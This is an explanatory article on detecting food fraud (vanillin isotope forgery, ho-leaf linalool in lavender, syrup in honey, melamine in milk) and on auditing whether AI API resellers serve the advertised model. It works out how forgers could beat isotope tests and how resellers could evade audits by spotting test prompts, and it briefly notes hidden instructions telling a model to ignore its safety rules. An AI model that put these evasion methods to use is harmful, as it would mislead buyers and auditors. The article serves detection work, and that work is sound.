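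The bulk δ13C is the average of the eight carbon positions, so raising it by 10‰ by changing only one position requires an 80‰ increase there. The methoxyl carbon of synthetic vanillin normally has a δ13C of −52 to −30‰, so the forgery would raise it to between +28 and +50‰. That is far above the range of −27.4 to −7.1‰ found in vanillin from orchids, even though the bulk value would look normal.

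A chemist can check this by heating the vanillin with hydriodic acid. The acid removes the methoxyl carbon as methyl iodide, which evaporates easily, and the chemist measures its isotopes separately. The test needs only a few milligrams of vanillin. Separating the methoxyl carbon would also expose added carbon-14. If all of it were in the methoxyl group, that carbon would have eight times the modern level, and the other seven would have none.

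Forgers could pass the methoxyl test by enriching the aldehyde group as well. If the increase is split between the two positions, each has to rise by only 40‰. A methoxyl carbon that started at −50‰ would end at −10‰, inside the natural range, and the bulk value would look right too. The chemist has to measure the aldehyde carbon to detect this forgery.

The methoxyl test can also fail to distinguish wood vanillin from pod vanillin, even when nobody has altered the isotopes. *Comparison of Carbon Isotope Ratio Measurement of the Vanillin Methoxy Group* reports overlapping values of −26 to −7‰ for pods and about −28 to −19‰ for the methoxyl groups in wood lignin. Vanillin made from rice is easy to recognise, at around −50‰. Testers can usually reject wood vanillin by also measuring the bulk value, because its bulk carbon is too light. A forger who corrected the bulk value of wood vanillin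 by enriching only the aldehyde group would pass both tests.

### Measuring every position

NMR can measure the carbon-13 at each of vanillin's eight carbon positions without breaking up the molecule. Carbon-13 nuclei respond to radio waves at frequencies that depend on the surrounding atoms, so each position produces its own peak, and the peak's area shows how much carbon-13 is there.

*Site-specific carbon isotope measurements of vanillin reference materials by nuclear magnetic resonance* (Le, Martineau and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation. If carbon-13 were spread evenly, each of the eight peaks would contribute 12.5% of the total area. A larger share means that the peak's position has more carbon-13 than average. NMR gives only these relative amounts, so the chemist also measures the bulk δ13C by burning some of the vanillin, and the eight results must average to that value.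 In the one-position forgery, the methoxyl peak would grow by about 8%, so if it started at 12.5% of the total area, it would end at about 13.4%.

Measuring such small differences is slow. Le and colleagues recorded five 140-minute spectra per sample, which took nearly 12 hours. Each sample used about 250 milligrams of vanillin, while the bulk measurement needed only 0.65 milligrams. The vanillin also has to be more than 99% pure. These requirements are much easier to meet with a drum of vanillin powder than with a tub of ice cream.

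Chemists can do the same with deuterium. This requires about a gram of vanillin, but deuterium varies much more than carbon-13 from one source to another. Perini and colleagues report that the method can detect additions of synthetic vanillin of about 5% or more. That limit matches European law, which allows a natural flavouring to name its source only if at least 95% of the flavouring component comes from it.

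Measuring isotopes at single positions in a molecule can separate products that have the same bulk value, even without forgery. *Site-specific hydrogen isotope measurements of vanillin by 2H-qNMR and GC-IRMS* gives the example of alcohol made from corn and from agave, which have similar bulk δ13C but significantly different values at their two carbon atoms.

Forgers also manipulated the isotopes of cinnamic aldehyde and benzaldehyde, the main flavour molecules of cinnamon and bitter almond. Culp and Prasad cite a 1990 paper by Culp and Noakes on how to identify these "isotopically manipulated" molecules. Benzaldehyde has seven carbon atoms, so raising its bulk value by 10‰ through one position requires raising that position by about 70‰, almost the same as for vanillin. In 1992 Culp and Noakes published a paper on detecting synthetic flavours by their hydrogen isotopes. Changing a molecule's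 carbon isotopes doesn't change its deuterium, so a forger has to correct both. Remaud, Debon and colleagues (1997), in *Authentication of Bitter Almond Oil and Cinnamon Oil*, showed that the amount of deuterium at each position in benzaldehyde reveals the molecule's origin and can expose adulteration in both oils.

### Vanillin from sugar

A newer kind of vanillin lets fraudsters match the δ13C of vanillin from pods without buying labelled chemicals. Manufacturers can use microbes to turn glucose into vanillin, and much industrial glucose comes from corn, a C4 plant. Wilde, Frandsen and colleagues (2019), in *Isotopic characterization of vanillin ex glucose by GC-IRMS*, found that this vanillin had a higher δ13C than vanillin from pods, the first such report for vanillin made by microbes. Until then, the cheap alternatives had all been below the pods' range, except for vanillin from corn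 ferulic acid, which was inside it. A fraudster can now blend a cheap ingredient above the range with one below it to get any value in between.

For example, a blend of 57% glucose vanillin at −12.5‰ and 43% petroleum vanillin at −30‰ has a value of −7.1 − 12.9 = −20.0‰, which is ordinary for vanilla from Madagascar. Wilde and colleagues describe such blending as a risk. Chen and colleagues call it a new kind of fraud that has already arisen, but they do not report a case of their own.

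Carbon-14 would expose this blend, because only 57% of its carbon is modern, but hydrogen might not. If the petroleum vanillin had a δ2H of +70‰, the blend would fall inside the published range for pods as long as the glucose vanillin had a δ2H between about −254 and −58‰. This is quite plausible, because Perini and colleagues give a range of −204 to −36‰ for vanillin made biologically from natural materials.

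A more careful fraudster could leave out the petroleum. Mixing 68% glucose vanillin at −12.5‰ with 32% rice vanillin at −36‰ also gives −20.0‰, and all of the carbon is modern. Vanillin from corn ferulic acid needs no blending, since it already falls between −19.9 and −19.0‰. To detect these, a laboratory would have to examine hydrogen isotopes, isotope ratios at individual positions in the molecule, or the other compounds in real vanilla.

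Wilde, Strucko and colleagues (2022), in *Authentication of vanillin ex glucose*, made vanillin from corn glucose and wheat glucose and found that each kept the isotopic composition of its sugar. Using carbon and hydrogen together, they could distinguish all of their glucose samples from other vanillin. This result is for unblended glucose vanillin. On a graph of δ13C against δ2H, a blend of two ingredients lies on the straight line between them, and that line can pass through the area where vanillin from pods falls.

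Much of this vanillin can legally be sold as "natural", because European rules allow that word for flavours that microbes make from natural raw materials. Claiming that it came from vanilla breaks the rules. Whether vanillin counts as natural can also depend on how it was made, which isotopes don't always show. Liu and colleagues studied vanillin that a flavour company had made from clove oil, some by fermentation, which can qualify as natural, and some by treatment with ozone, which they class as chemical synthesis. With four samples of each, they found no significant difference in carbon, hydrogen or oxygen isotopes, and carbon-14 did not separate them either. The sample was small, but the result makes sense because both methods start with the same molecule and keep most of its atoms.

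The same experiment showed that hydrogen values can shift without any fraud. Vanillin that the manufacturer purified by crystallising it from an organic solvent had a lower δ2H than vanillin made without this step. The clove samples ranged from −72 to −46‰, and the differences corresponded to this step rather than to the method of synthesis. One of vanillin's eight hydrogen atoms is loosely held and can swap places with hydrogen from the solvent. The manufacturer used water from places as far apart as Thailand and Tibet, but this made little difference.

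### What ten pods looked like

To describe authentic vanilla in more detail, Chen and colleagues measured its minor compounds as well as its vanillin. They made extracts from ten samples of pods. The vanillin in the seven *planifolia* samples, from Madagascar, Mexico and Réunion, had a δ13C of −20.5 to −19.1‰. The three *tahitensis* samples, from French Polynesia and Papua New Guinea, fell between −16.7 and −16.4‰. The two species did not overlap in these samples, although their published ranges do.

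The δ2H values of the ten pods ranged from −99 to −63‰, much narrower than the published range of −115 to −3‰. A tester who used these ten samples as the reference set would catch more fraud. For example, replacing 30% of a natural vanillin at −70‰ with synthetic vanillin at +70‰ gives a mixture at −28‰, which is within the published range but far outside the range of the ten pods. But ten samples are too few to show how much genuine vanilla varies. The only sample from Papua New Guinea had the lowest value, and without it the lowest would have been −82‰.

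The chemists also looked for ethyl vanillin, a synthetic flavouring three to four times as strong as vanillin, and found none in any of the ten extracts. Fresh pods store ordinary vanillin bound to sugar and release it during curing, so the chemists then searched for ethyl vanillin in that form and found none. This supports the usual practice of treating ethyl vanillin as a marker of fraud. Its isotopes would have been less useful, because the batch that the chemists added to a commercial extract for comparison had a δ13C of −22.0‰, just inside the range for vanillin from pods.

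The minor compounds had surprisingly low δ13C values. Vanillyl alcohol, which differs from vanillin by only two hydrogen atoms, measured −31.7 to −28.9‰, roughly 10‰ below the vanillin. Two other compounds were also lower than the vanillin, at −28.1 to −26.7‰ and −26.7 to −24.7‰. If larger studies confirm these values, fraud could become harder, because a forger who adds the minor compounds to imitate a real extract would have to match the isotopes of each one. The values also mean that a tester cannot assume every compound in a CAM plant has the carbon values typical of CAM plants.

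### What it costs to forge, and to check

Chemists are still looking for finer measurements. *Clumped methyl isotopes to trace origins of flavors and laboratory standards* (2022) measured how often two heavy atoms, such as carbon-13 and deuterium, occur in the same methyl group. Methanol and syringic acid from different sources gave values consistent with those of synthetic vanillin. It is too early to say how useful this method will be for vanilla.

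Hoffmann thinks a forger could beat even the position-by-position tests, but only by building the molecule in the laboratory the way the plant does. He expects that this would be a major scientific achievement and very expensive, which defeats the purpose of replacing an expensive product with a cheap one. In his view, economics decides whether a forger succeeds. At the prices Chen and colleagues give, a forger can gain at most about $4,400 per kilogram, minus whatever he spends on labelled chemicals or better raw materials. Glucose vanillin costs more than petroleum vanillin but far less than vanillin from pods, so blending it in preserves most of the profit. Buyers also have limited budgets, and few will pay for 12 hours of NMR to check a small bottle of extract.

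## What can a laboratory not conclude from the finished product?

Some frauds would go undetected even if the buyer could afford every test. If a fraudster adds a natural ingredient that closely matches the real one, a chemist may find nothing unusual. In other cases the chemist finds something unusual, but people disagree about whether fraud caused it.

### Natural linalool in lavender oil

Ho leaf oil, which comes from the leaves of the camphor tree, is rich in linalool. NutraIngredients' *BAPP lab guidance lays out methods to detect adulteration in lavender oil* (2023) lists linalool-rich fractions of other natural oils as reported adulterants of lavender. Most of the tests described so far would not detect them. Their linalool contains no dihydrolinalool and has a modern level of carbon-14. Camphor trees and lavender are both C3 plants, so their carbon-13 values are likely to overlap.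 Even an oil whose linalool came entirely from ho leaf, with 3.8% in the S form, would pass both chiral limits for lavender.

Hydrogen isotopes would probably not help much either, because ho leaf linalool is natural. *Authenticity assessment of lavender oils using GC-P-IRMS* found that hydrogen isotopes clearly separate natural linalool from synthetic. Khatri, Paolini and colleagues (2023), in *Botanical characterization and authentication of lavender essential oil*, used carbon and hydrogen isotopes together and detected adulteration when more than 15% of the main components were synthetic. The δ2H of ho leaf linalool depends partly on the local rainwater, so it might be distinguishable from lavender grown on one known farm, but probably not from the full range of lavender grown worldwide.

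Satyal and Sorensen (2016) warn in *Authentication of Lavender Essential Oil* that carbon-14 and chiral tests often miss this kind of addition. They suggest looking for traces of minor compounds from the other plant, such as copaene and aromadendrene. Both boil at much higher temperatures than linalool, so a careful distillation would leave most of them behind.

When every other test fails, St-Gelais recommends checking the proportions of the oil's own components. Suppose a lavender oil has 30% linalool and 35% linalyl acetate, and the fraudster adds enough ho leaf linalool to make up 10% of the finished oil. Linalool rises to 37% and linalyl acetate falls to 31.5%, and both stay within the pharmacopoeia's ranges. The oil now has more linalool than linalyl acetate, but this also happens without fraud. Satyal and Sorensen analysed a laboratory-distilled Chinese lavender oil that contained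 53.9% linalool. They explain that slightly acidic water in the still can turn linalyl acetate into linalool.

A fraudster who also adds linalyl acetate takes a bigger risk. He can make it by reacting ho leaf linalool with acetic anhydride. If the reaction preserves the linalool's handedness, 3.8% of the new acetate will be the S form, compared with about 0.6% of the acetate in lavender. The oil would then exceed the pharmacopoeia's 1% limit if the new acetate made up more than an eighth of its total linalyl acetate. If the acetic anhydride came from petroleum, which contains no carbon-14, so would two of the new acetate's 12 carbon atoms, although a laboratory would have to isolate the acetate to notice the missing carbon-14. Adding only ho leaf linalool avoids both problems, so a modest amount of purified material would probably pass every usual test.

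### What made 147 honeys "suspicious"

Honey is mostly fructose, glucose and water, and so are many of the syrups that fraudsters add to it. In 2021 honey imported into the EU cost an average of €2.32 a kilogram, while rice syrup cost €0.40 to €0.60. These prices come from *EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector* (Ždiniaková, Lörchner and colleagues, 2023), which reports tests of imported honey for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service. Authorities in 15 EU countries, Norway and Switzerland randomly sampled 320 consignments, mostly at border posts, and the laboratory received the samples between October 2021 and February 2022.

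One of the tests compared the carbon-13 in different parts of the same honey. The sugars and the protein in genuine honey usually have similar values, so the protein is a built-in reference. Earlier researchers analysed 451 authentic honeys and proposed, for example, that the values for fructose and protein should differ by no more than 2.1‰. The JRC widened this limit to about 2.5‰ to allow for measurement error.

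The other tests looked for five markers of syrup:

- chains of six to nine sugar units
- longer chains, which remain when enzymes break down starch incompletely
- mannose, a sugar found in some syrups
- difructose anhydride, which forms when fructose is heated
- AFGP, a marker for rice syrup

A honey was "suspicious" if it failed the isotope test or contained any of these markers. Of the 320 honeys, 147 (46%) were suspicious, and the chemists found two or more markers in 44% of those. They could not estimate how much syrup any honey contained, and their accreditation did not cover the methods. Ždiniaková and colleagues warn against generalising the results beyond the sampling period.

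Flagging a honey when any one test is positive catches more fraud, but it also produces more false positives. The actual rates are unknown, but if each of six independent tests wrongly flagged 2% of genuine honeys, together they would wrongly flag about 11%.

The British government asked a group of experts to review the methods. In Defra's *Review of methods applied in the 'From the Hives' survey* (2025), they object to the word "suspicious" and prefer "flag for further investigation". They also note that the JRC did not publish the detection limits for mannose, difructose anhydride or AFGP, which makes it hard to judge whether a positive result came from syrup or from a natural trace. Linden and chestnut honeys naturally contain mannose, and heating honey can produce difructose anhydride. The experts give much more weight to the isotope test and to AFGP, which nobody has reported as a natural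 component of honey. Even the isotope test needs care with mānuka honey, because its protein can naturally lose carbon-13, and the 451 reference honeys do not appear to have included any mānuka.

The most important disagreement is about honey from China, which supplied 66 of the 147 suspicious consignments. Bees normally ripen honey in the comb, where their enzymes break down longer sugars and much of the water evaporates. Many Chinese producers harvest earlier and remove the water with machines. The UK experts say long sugar chains may survive in this honey because the enzymes had less time to work.

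Defra's *Framework for interrogation of honey authenticity databases* (2025) uses mannose to illustrate how much the strength of a test result depends on the reference set. It assumes that 95% of adulterated honeys contain mannose. If only 1% of genuine honeys do, mannose is 95 times as likely to be found in an adulterated honey as in a genuine one, which is a likelihood ratio of 95. But 25% of the honeys in one published survey contained mannose, as did 8% in another. If all those honeys were genuine, the ratio would be about 4 based on the first survey and 12 based on the second.

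The probability that a particular jar is adulterated also depends on how common fraud is. Food Manufacture's *Honey authenticity* (2026) quotes Michael Walker, who chaired both British groups, as saying that published estimates of honey fraud range from 10 to 70%, depending on the jurisdiction. If the true rate is 10%, a likelihood ratio of 95 means that a honey with mannose is about 91% likely to be adulterated, while a ratio of 4 makes it about 30% likely. If the true rate is 70%, even the lower ratio gives about 90%.

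In the survey behind the 25% figure, all 15 Chinese acacia honeys sampled on the Italian market contained mannose, and none of the European ones did. The argument is hard to settle because importers can attribute the mannose to early harvesting, while European beekeepers can attribute it to fraud. One Chinese honey from an authenticated source contained no mannose, which favours the beekeepers, but it is only one sample. According to Defra's framework, no experiment has yet shown that early harvesting and drying produce mannose.

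### The dispute over NMR and DNA

Laboratories also use NMR to compare a honey's whole pattern of signals with the patterns of genuine honeys. This can reveal fraud that has no known marker. The instrument maker Bruker says in New Food's *The bitter taste of honey analysis* that its database contains 18,000 honeys from many countries. Critics object that outsiders cannot check what is in such databases. The European Commission warns that NMR and similar methods may falsely flag honey from a rarely encountered origin.

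This is a particular concern for Britain because, according to the Food Standards Agency, European laboratories do most NMR tests of UK honey, but British blends contain more honey from China, Mexico and Argentina than most European honey does. The agency says US customs has adopted NMR to test all honey imports, while neither the UK nor the EU accepts it as a yes/no test. The agency's *From beehive to jar* (2021) advises local authorities not to take enforcement action based on NMR results alone.

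DNA tests have caused a newer dispute. Honey contains traces of DNA from plants, bees and microbes, which a laboratory can compare with the DNA in genuine honeys. Asian Trader's *British beekeepers urge retailers to stock local honey* reports that a beekeepers' network sent 30 samples to Celvia, an Estonian laboratory with a database of more than 500 honeys. Of the 25 supermarket samples, 24 failed, and the one that passed was British. All five samples from British beekeepers passed. Either widespread fraud or a database with too few honeys from the countries that supply British supermarkets would explain these results.

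In Germany, professional beekeepers' associations had supermarket honeys tested, and the laboratory classified 80% as "not authentic" (Heuvel, 2026, *Süßer Betrug*). The supermarket company REWE replied that it already had a wide range of quality checks (IamExpat, *Lidl, REWE, Penny and Edeka accused of selling "fake" honey in Germany*). The Deutscher Imkerbund (2025), another German beekeepers' association, said the results would probably not stand up in court because the two laboratories involved had not been open about their procedures. Germany's national reference centre for food authenticity was still evaluating DNA methods in June 2025 and had no access to the documents behind the results in the media (Max Rubner-Institut, 2025, *Projects of the NRZ-Authent concerning Honey Authenticity Control*).

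The Austrian branch of SPAR took honeys off its shelves for testing and put them back after they passed a DNA test and another analysis, according to Malay Mail (2025).

In June 2026 Celvia announced that the Estonian accreditation body had accredited its test under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories (American Bee Journal's *Honey DNA Analysis Test Receives ISO 17025 Accreditation* (2026)). This resolves some of the doubts about the laboratory's competence, but it does not show that some 500 honeys are enough to represent the world's production. To find out, researchers would need honeys that independent inspectors had followed from the hive to the drum, including early-harvested Chinese ones. Such a collection would do more to settle the dispute than another supermarket survey.

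### How melamine passed for protein

An accurate reading can also mislead if the test measures something other than what the buyer wants. Dairies pay for protein, but for more than a century chemists have often estimated it by measuring nitrogen. In the Kjeldahl method, they boil the milk in sulphuric acid, which turns the nitrogen in its proteins into ammonium, and then measure the ammonium. They multiply the nitrogen by 6.38 to estimate the protein, because milk protein is about 16% nitrogen. This works well as long as nearly all the nitrogen comes from protein.

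In 2008 Chinese authorities found that suppliers had watered down milk and hidden it by adding melamine, a chemical used to make plastics. The test estimates protein from nitrogen, and melamine is two thirds nitrogen by weight, so each gram counts as about 4.25 grams of protein. If a litre of milk contains 32 grams of protein and a supplier replaces a fifth of the milk with water, the protein falls to 25.6 grams, but adding 1.5 grams of melamine brings the reading back to 32. Melamine in infant formula made about 300,000 children ill, many with kidney stones, and at least six died.

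Chemists can prevent this trick by adding an acid that makes the proteins clump together and measuring only the nitrogen in the clumps, since melamine stays dissolved. They can also test for melamine itself, but that would not reveal a different nitrogen-rich chemical.

On 2 December 2026 Airborne Honey recalled a mānuka honey in New Zealand, in a case that may involve a related trick. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Airborne mānuka honey recalled due to a possible illegal addition* (2026) cites information suggesting that someone had added synthetic dihydroxyacetone before the honey reached the company. Mānuka nectar naturally contains this substance, which slowly turns into methylglyoxal in the honey. Sellers grade mānuka honey by its level of methylglyoxal, an antibacterial compound. Added dihydroxyacetone would also turn into methylglyoxal, so a test would measure the compound correctly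 but would no longer show how much of it came from mānuka flowers.

### When the law depends on the process

European law lets a manufacturer call a flavouring substance natural only if it occurs in nature and the manufacturer obtained it from plant, animal or microbial material by physical, enzymatic or microbiological methods. Vanillin made from cloves can therefore qualify if it is produced by fermentation, but not if it is produced with ozone. Linalool distilled from ho leaves is also natural, but selling it as part of a pure lavender oil is fraud.

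Legal definitions of honey also specify how it is made. The international Codex standard allows honey from any honeybee, while EU law recognises only honey from *Apis mellifera*, the western honeybee. Both require the bees to make it from nectar or other plant juices, some of which they collect from insects.

Beekeepers often feed their bees sugar syrup to help them survive the winter. This is legal, but feeding them during the main nectar flow conflicts with the definition of honey, as the European Commission's *Questions and answers surrounding Honey adulteration* (2023) explains. A trace of rice syrup in a jar could therefore come from legitimate winter feeding, improper summer feeding, or a packer pouring syrup into the tank. The amount of syrup gives some indication of its source. The experts in Defra's review think that honey with less than 5 to 10% syrup is more likely to contain leftover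 feed than to be a deliberate fraud, but the JRC's methods could not measure the amount.

### Why inspectors also check the invoices

To distinguish these cases, investigators need evidence of what people did. The Commission therefore followed up the JRC's results with inspections of businesses and their documents, computers and phone records. It says investigators examined 44 operators, but gives the number sanctioned as seven in one place and nine in another. Authorities rejected, recalled, withdrew or downgraded 340 tons of honey.

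The investigators found evidence that exporters and importers had worked together to add syrup to honey and forge records of its origin. Some had regularly sent their blends to accredited laboratories and adjusted the recipe until the tests were unlikely to detect the syrup. A clean certificate from a good laboratory can therefore be part of the fraud. Most national authorities used official laboratory methods, which are less effective at detecting sophisticated adulteration. The Commission concluded that some of the suspicious honey had remained on the market undetected.

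It is easy to forge a single record but harder to make a whole set of them agree. Defra's framework recommends following up laboratory results with audits, inspections and a quantity check called a mass balance. If a packer bought 100 tonnes of honey, sold 140 and has none left from earlier years, at least 40 tonnes must have come from somewhere else, even if every jar passes every test. Like the French comparison of vanillin with imported pods, the check cannot show which products contain the extra material, and it cannot detect syrup that the packer's supplier had already added to the 100 tonnes. An inspector can extend the check to the supplier's purchases, or look for unexplained deliveries of syrup.

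When a laboratory reports no adulteration in a honey sample, it has shown only that the sample contains no detectable amount of the substances it tested for. This result doesn't confirm where the honey came from. Pollen can provide evidence of origin. Eurofins (2026), a company that sells honey testing, calls pollen analysis indispensable for this purpose because chemical methods alone cannot fully confirm origin. But the Commission was investigating the removal of pollen to hide where honey came from. Even a convincing match with Ukrainian honey would not identify the beekeeper.

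This limitation matters more under the EU's new labelling rules, which took effect in June 2026. Labels on honey blends must now list the countries of origin in descending order, generally with each country's percentage. A laboratory might notice that a blend looks nothing like honey from the countries on its label, but it would have great difficulty telling whether the blend was 40% Ukrainian or 30%. An inspector who wants to check that figure has to start with the packer's purchase records.

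## Can a customer tell whether the AI model being served is the one advertised?

Unlike a honey inspector, who can ask for the packer's invoices, a customer who doubts an AI service usually has only its answers as evidence. Most tests therefore compare those answers with answers from a source the customer trusts.

Simpler checks don't work well. A customer can ask the model for its name, but *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* notes that this misses differences in size, version and quantisation. Exam scores can also mislead. *Real Money, Fake Models* found a reseller whose "GPT-4o-mini" answered more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%. Only a harder mathematics test separated them clearly, with scores of 14.4% and 3.3%.

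### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) framed the problem as a two-sample test, the form that later tests adopted. An auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. The auditor then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer is as likely from one source as from the other. If the models match, answers from different sets should differ no more than answers from the same set.

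Models write in short pieces of text called tokens. To measure how similar two answers are, Gao and colleagues line them up and count the positions where both have the same token. They then calculate a distance between the two sets:

distance = average similarity of two trusted answers + average similarity of two service answers − 2 × average similarity of one of each

Suppose two trusted answers match in 12 positions on average, two service answers match in 14, and a trusted answer and a service answer match in 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the same model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To see how large a distance can arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the distance. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 8 or more, the p-value is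 about 0.01.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. With a false positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered copies of the models. Some copies were quantised, and others had a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Complete replacements were easier to detect. The test caught every swap between 13 models except some within Meta's Llama family, where its power fell to about 75%.

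In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Llama models, and flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. They used a stricter false positive rate of 1%, at which 31 honest endpoints should produce less than one false alarm on average. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

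A large distance doesn't show that a provider used another model. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo, an entirely different model. But Perplexity's answers were also unusually similar to one another, which a lower temperature setting could explain.

### One answer per prompt

A provider could easily notice a customer who sends the same prompt ten times. The rank-based test avoids this by sending each prompt to the service only once. It works as follows:

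1. The auditor picks 100 ordinary prompts from real conversations and collects one answer to each from the service.
2. A trusted copy on the auditor's own computer answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The auditor gives every answer a score. At each position, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear, so a predictable answer gets a low score.
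4. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local scores. If 30 local answers score lower, its position is 0.30.
5. The auditor checks whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and flags the service if the p-value is below 0.05.

The fifth step works because an honest service's answer comes from the same model as the local answers, so it is equally likely to fall at any position among them. Answers from another model tend to bunch up at one end or in the middle.

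The paper averages the test's power over every substitution rate from 0 to 100%, so a test that flagged 5% of services at random would score 0.05. The rank-based test scored 0.64 for a 4-bit copy of a small Llama model and 0.39 for a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9b-it. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral it scored 0.05, no better than chance, though an 8-bit copy that answers almost exactly like the original does the customer little harm. Hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

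The rank-based test was also less sensitive to trivial differences than the test of Gao and colleagues. Their test flagged a Mistral model served by Hugging Face every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. Once the space was restored, their test flagged the model 21% of the time, close to the rank-based test's 19%.

### What counts as the same model?

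Genuine copies of a model can give different answers. Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. The rank-based test has a nominal false positive rate of 5%, but it flagged a genuine Llama model 9.4% of the time when the only difference was the type of Nvidia chip.

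Auditors also disagree about which levels of numerical precision are acceptable. Gao and colleagues accept a service that matches Meta's weights at either 32 or 16 bits per weight. The rank-based paper treats a 4-bit copy as a substitution, while *API-TAIL* includes some 4-bit copies among its legitimate configurations. As with early-harvested honey, people have to decide what belongs in the reference set.

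*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, tries to allow for honest variation in settings. Its auditor also needs the model's weights, and collects one answer to each of about 200 prompts. The auditor uses a trusted copy of the model to calculate how improbable each answer is compared with what the model would normally write. A higher temperature makes all of a provider's answers somewhat less probable, so the auditor adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the batch as a whole looks normal. Answers from a different model should still stand out, so the auditor counts the answers whose improbability is more than three standard deviations above the expected value.

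To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest services with 16 to 19 combinations of settings, including repetition penalties, a default system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the customer's question) and lower precision. For each combination, the auditor finds the count that 95% of honest audits stay at or below, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold.

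The choice of settings strongly affects the test's results. The test flagged the developer's own service for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in 27% of audits when the researchers left out the penalties, but in only 3.5% when they included them.

Allowing for so many settings makes fraud harder to detect. The *API-TAIL* researchers recalibrated the two older tests to allow for the same settings, and with 200 requests neither had any power to detect a service that used a substitute model for 10% of its short answers. The comparison may be somewhat unfair because the researchers adapted the older tests themselves. But even with its usual ten answers per prompt, the test of Gao and colleagues failed to detect either of two substitutes at substitution rates of up to 25%.

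The test in *API-TAIL* can still flag a change in instructions as a change of model. One provider openly added its own system prompt to Qwen3.8-27B, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

### Diluting a service

A provider can dilute its service by sending some requests to a cheaper model, much as a fraudster dilutes lavender oil with synthetic linalool. If each answer has a 5% chance of coming from the cheaper model, an auditor who sends 100 requests has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of receiving at least one substitute answer, but may not recognise it.

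Many tests look for a shift in an average. If a share f of the answers comes from a substitute whose average score differs from the genuine model's by d, the overall average moves by f × d. The same arithmetic gave the carbon isotope value of mixed vanillin. The random error in the average of n scores is s/√n, where s is their standard deviation. The shift divided by the random error is therefore

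f × d × √n ÷ s

If f halves, √n has to double, so the auditor needs four times as many requests. Suppose the substitute's scores differ by one standard deviation and the auditor wants the shift to be three times the random error. At a substitution rate of 10%, this takes 900 requests. At 5% it takes 3,600, and at 1% it takes 90,000.

*API-TAIL* counts odd answers instead of averaging, which is more like looking for a marker compound. Because genuine answers sometimes look odd too, the auditor flags a service only when the count passes a threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, that means at least eight odd answers in 200. A provider that substitutes 5% of its answers will supply about ten substitutes in a sample that size. When the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, the test detected it only 9 to 11% of the time.

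Longer answers give the auditor more evidence. The table shows the power of *API-TAIL* when customers ask Qwen3.8-27B for answers of up to 400 tokens with the provider's default settings:

| Substitute | 10% substituted, 100 requests | 5% substituted, 200 requests | 5% substituted, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 94% | 74% | 92% |
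| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller related model | 88% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 41% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The expected number of substitute answers is ten in both of the first two columns, but the power is lower in the second because those answers are mixed with more genuine ones. For the two related models, when the substitution rate is halved, it takes roughly four times as many requests to reach the same power, as in the calculation for averages.

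The last two rows are for the same older model on two services. Even with 25% substituted and 400 requests, the test caught the version from the developer's platform only 7% of the time, but the other every time. The difference probably comes from how the two services run the model. Someone who tested only one would get a very misleading idea of how well the audit works.

Dilution might also be harder to detect in practice than in these experiments, because the researchers created the mixtures by choosing answers at random. A provider can choose when to substitute, for example only at busy times or for long requests. A few drops from a well-mixed bottle of oil represent the whole bottle, but 200 requests sent on a quiet Sunday may all reach the genuine model.

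### Checking a reseller against the developer

When a model's weights are private, as Claude's are, an auditor can compare a reseller's responses with those from the developer's own API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheap test of this kind. It uses five short prompts that ask the model to choose from a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Different models tend to choose different options.

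The auditor first sends each of five prompts to the developer's API 1,000 times and stores the results. To audit a reseller, the auditor sends it each prompt 50 times, or 250 requests in all, and compares how often each option appears. Suppose the official model gives 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers and the reseller's model gives it in 15 of 50. If both were the same model, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 30,000 audits.

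The auditor then combines the five p-values, giving the most weight to the smallest. If one is 0.0001 and the others are 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005. The reseller therefore gains little by recognising four of the prompts and sending them to the genuine model, but it passes the test if it recognises all five. Fifty repetitions of the same odd question are not hard to spot, and Miao and colleagues list this kind of evasion as a problem for future work.

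The experiments covered 16 models and all 240 ways of replacing one with another. Complete replacement was usually easy to detect, with average p-values between about 0.001 and 0.0001. For the four advertised models with reported accuracy, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time with 50 answers per prompt. For each, this average covers 15 substitutes and only one honest service, so the test could still have wrongly flagged the honest service up to 8% of the time. An audit of one of these four models cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

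Miao and colleagues only simulated partial substitution, by mixing stored answers. When half of the answers came from a substitute, the estimate of that share was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200. Here too, halving the error took four times as many requests.

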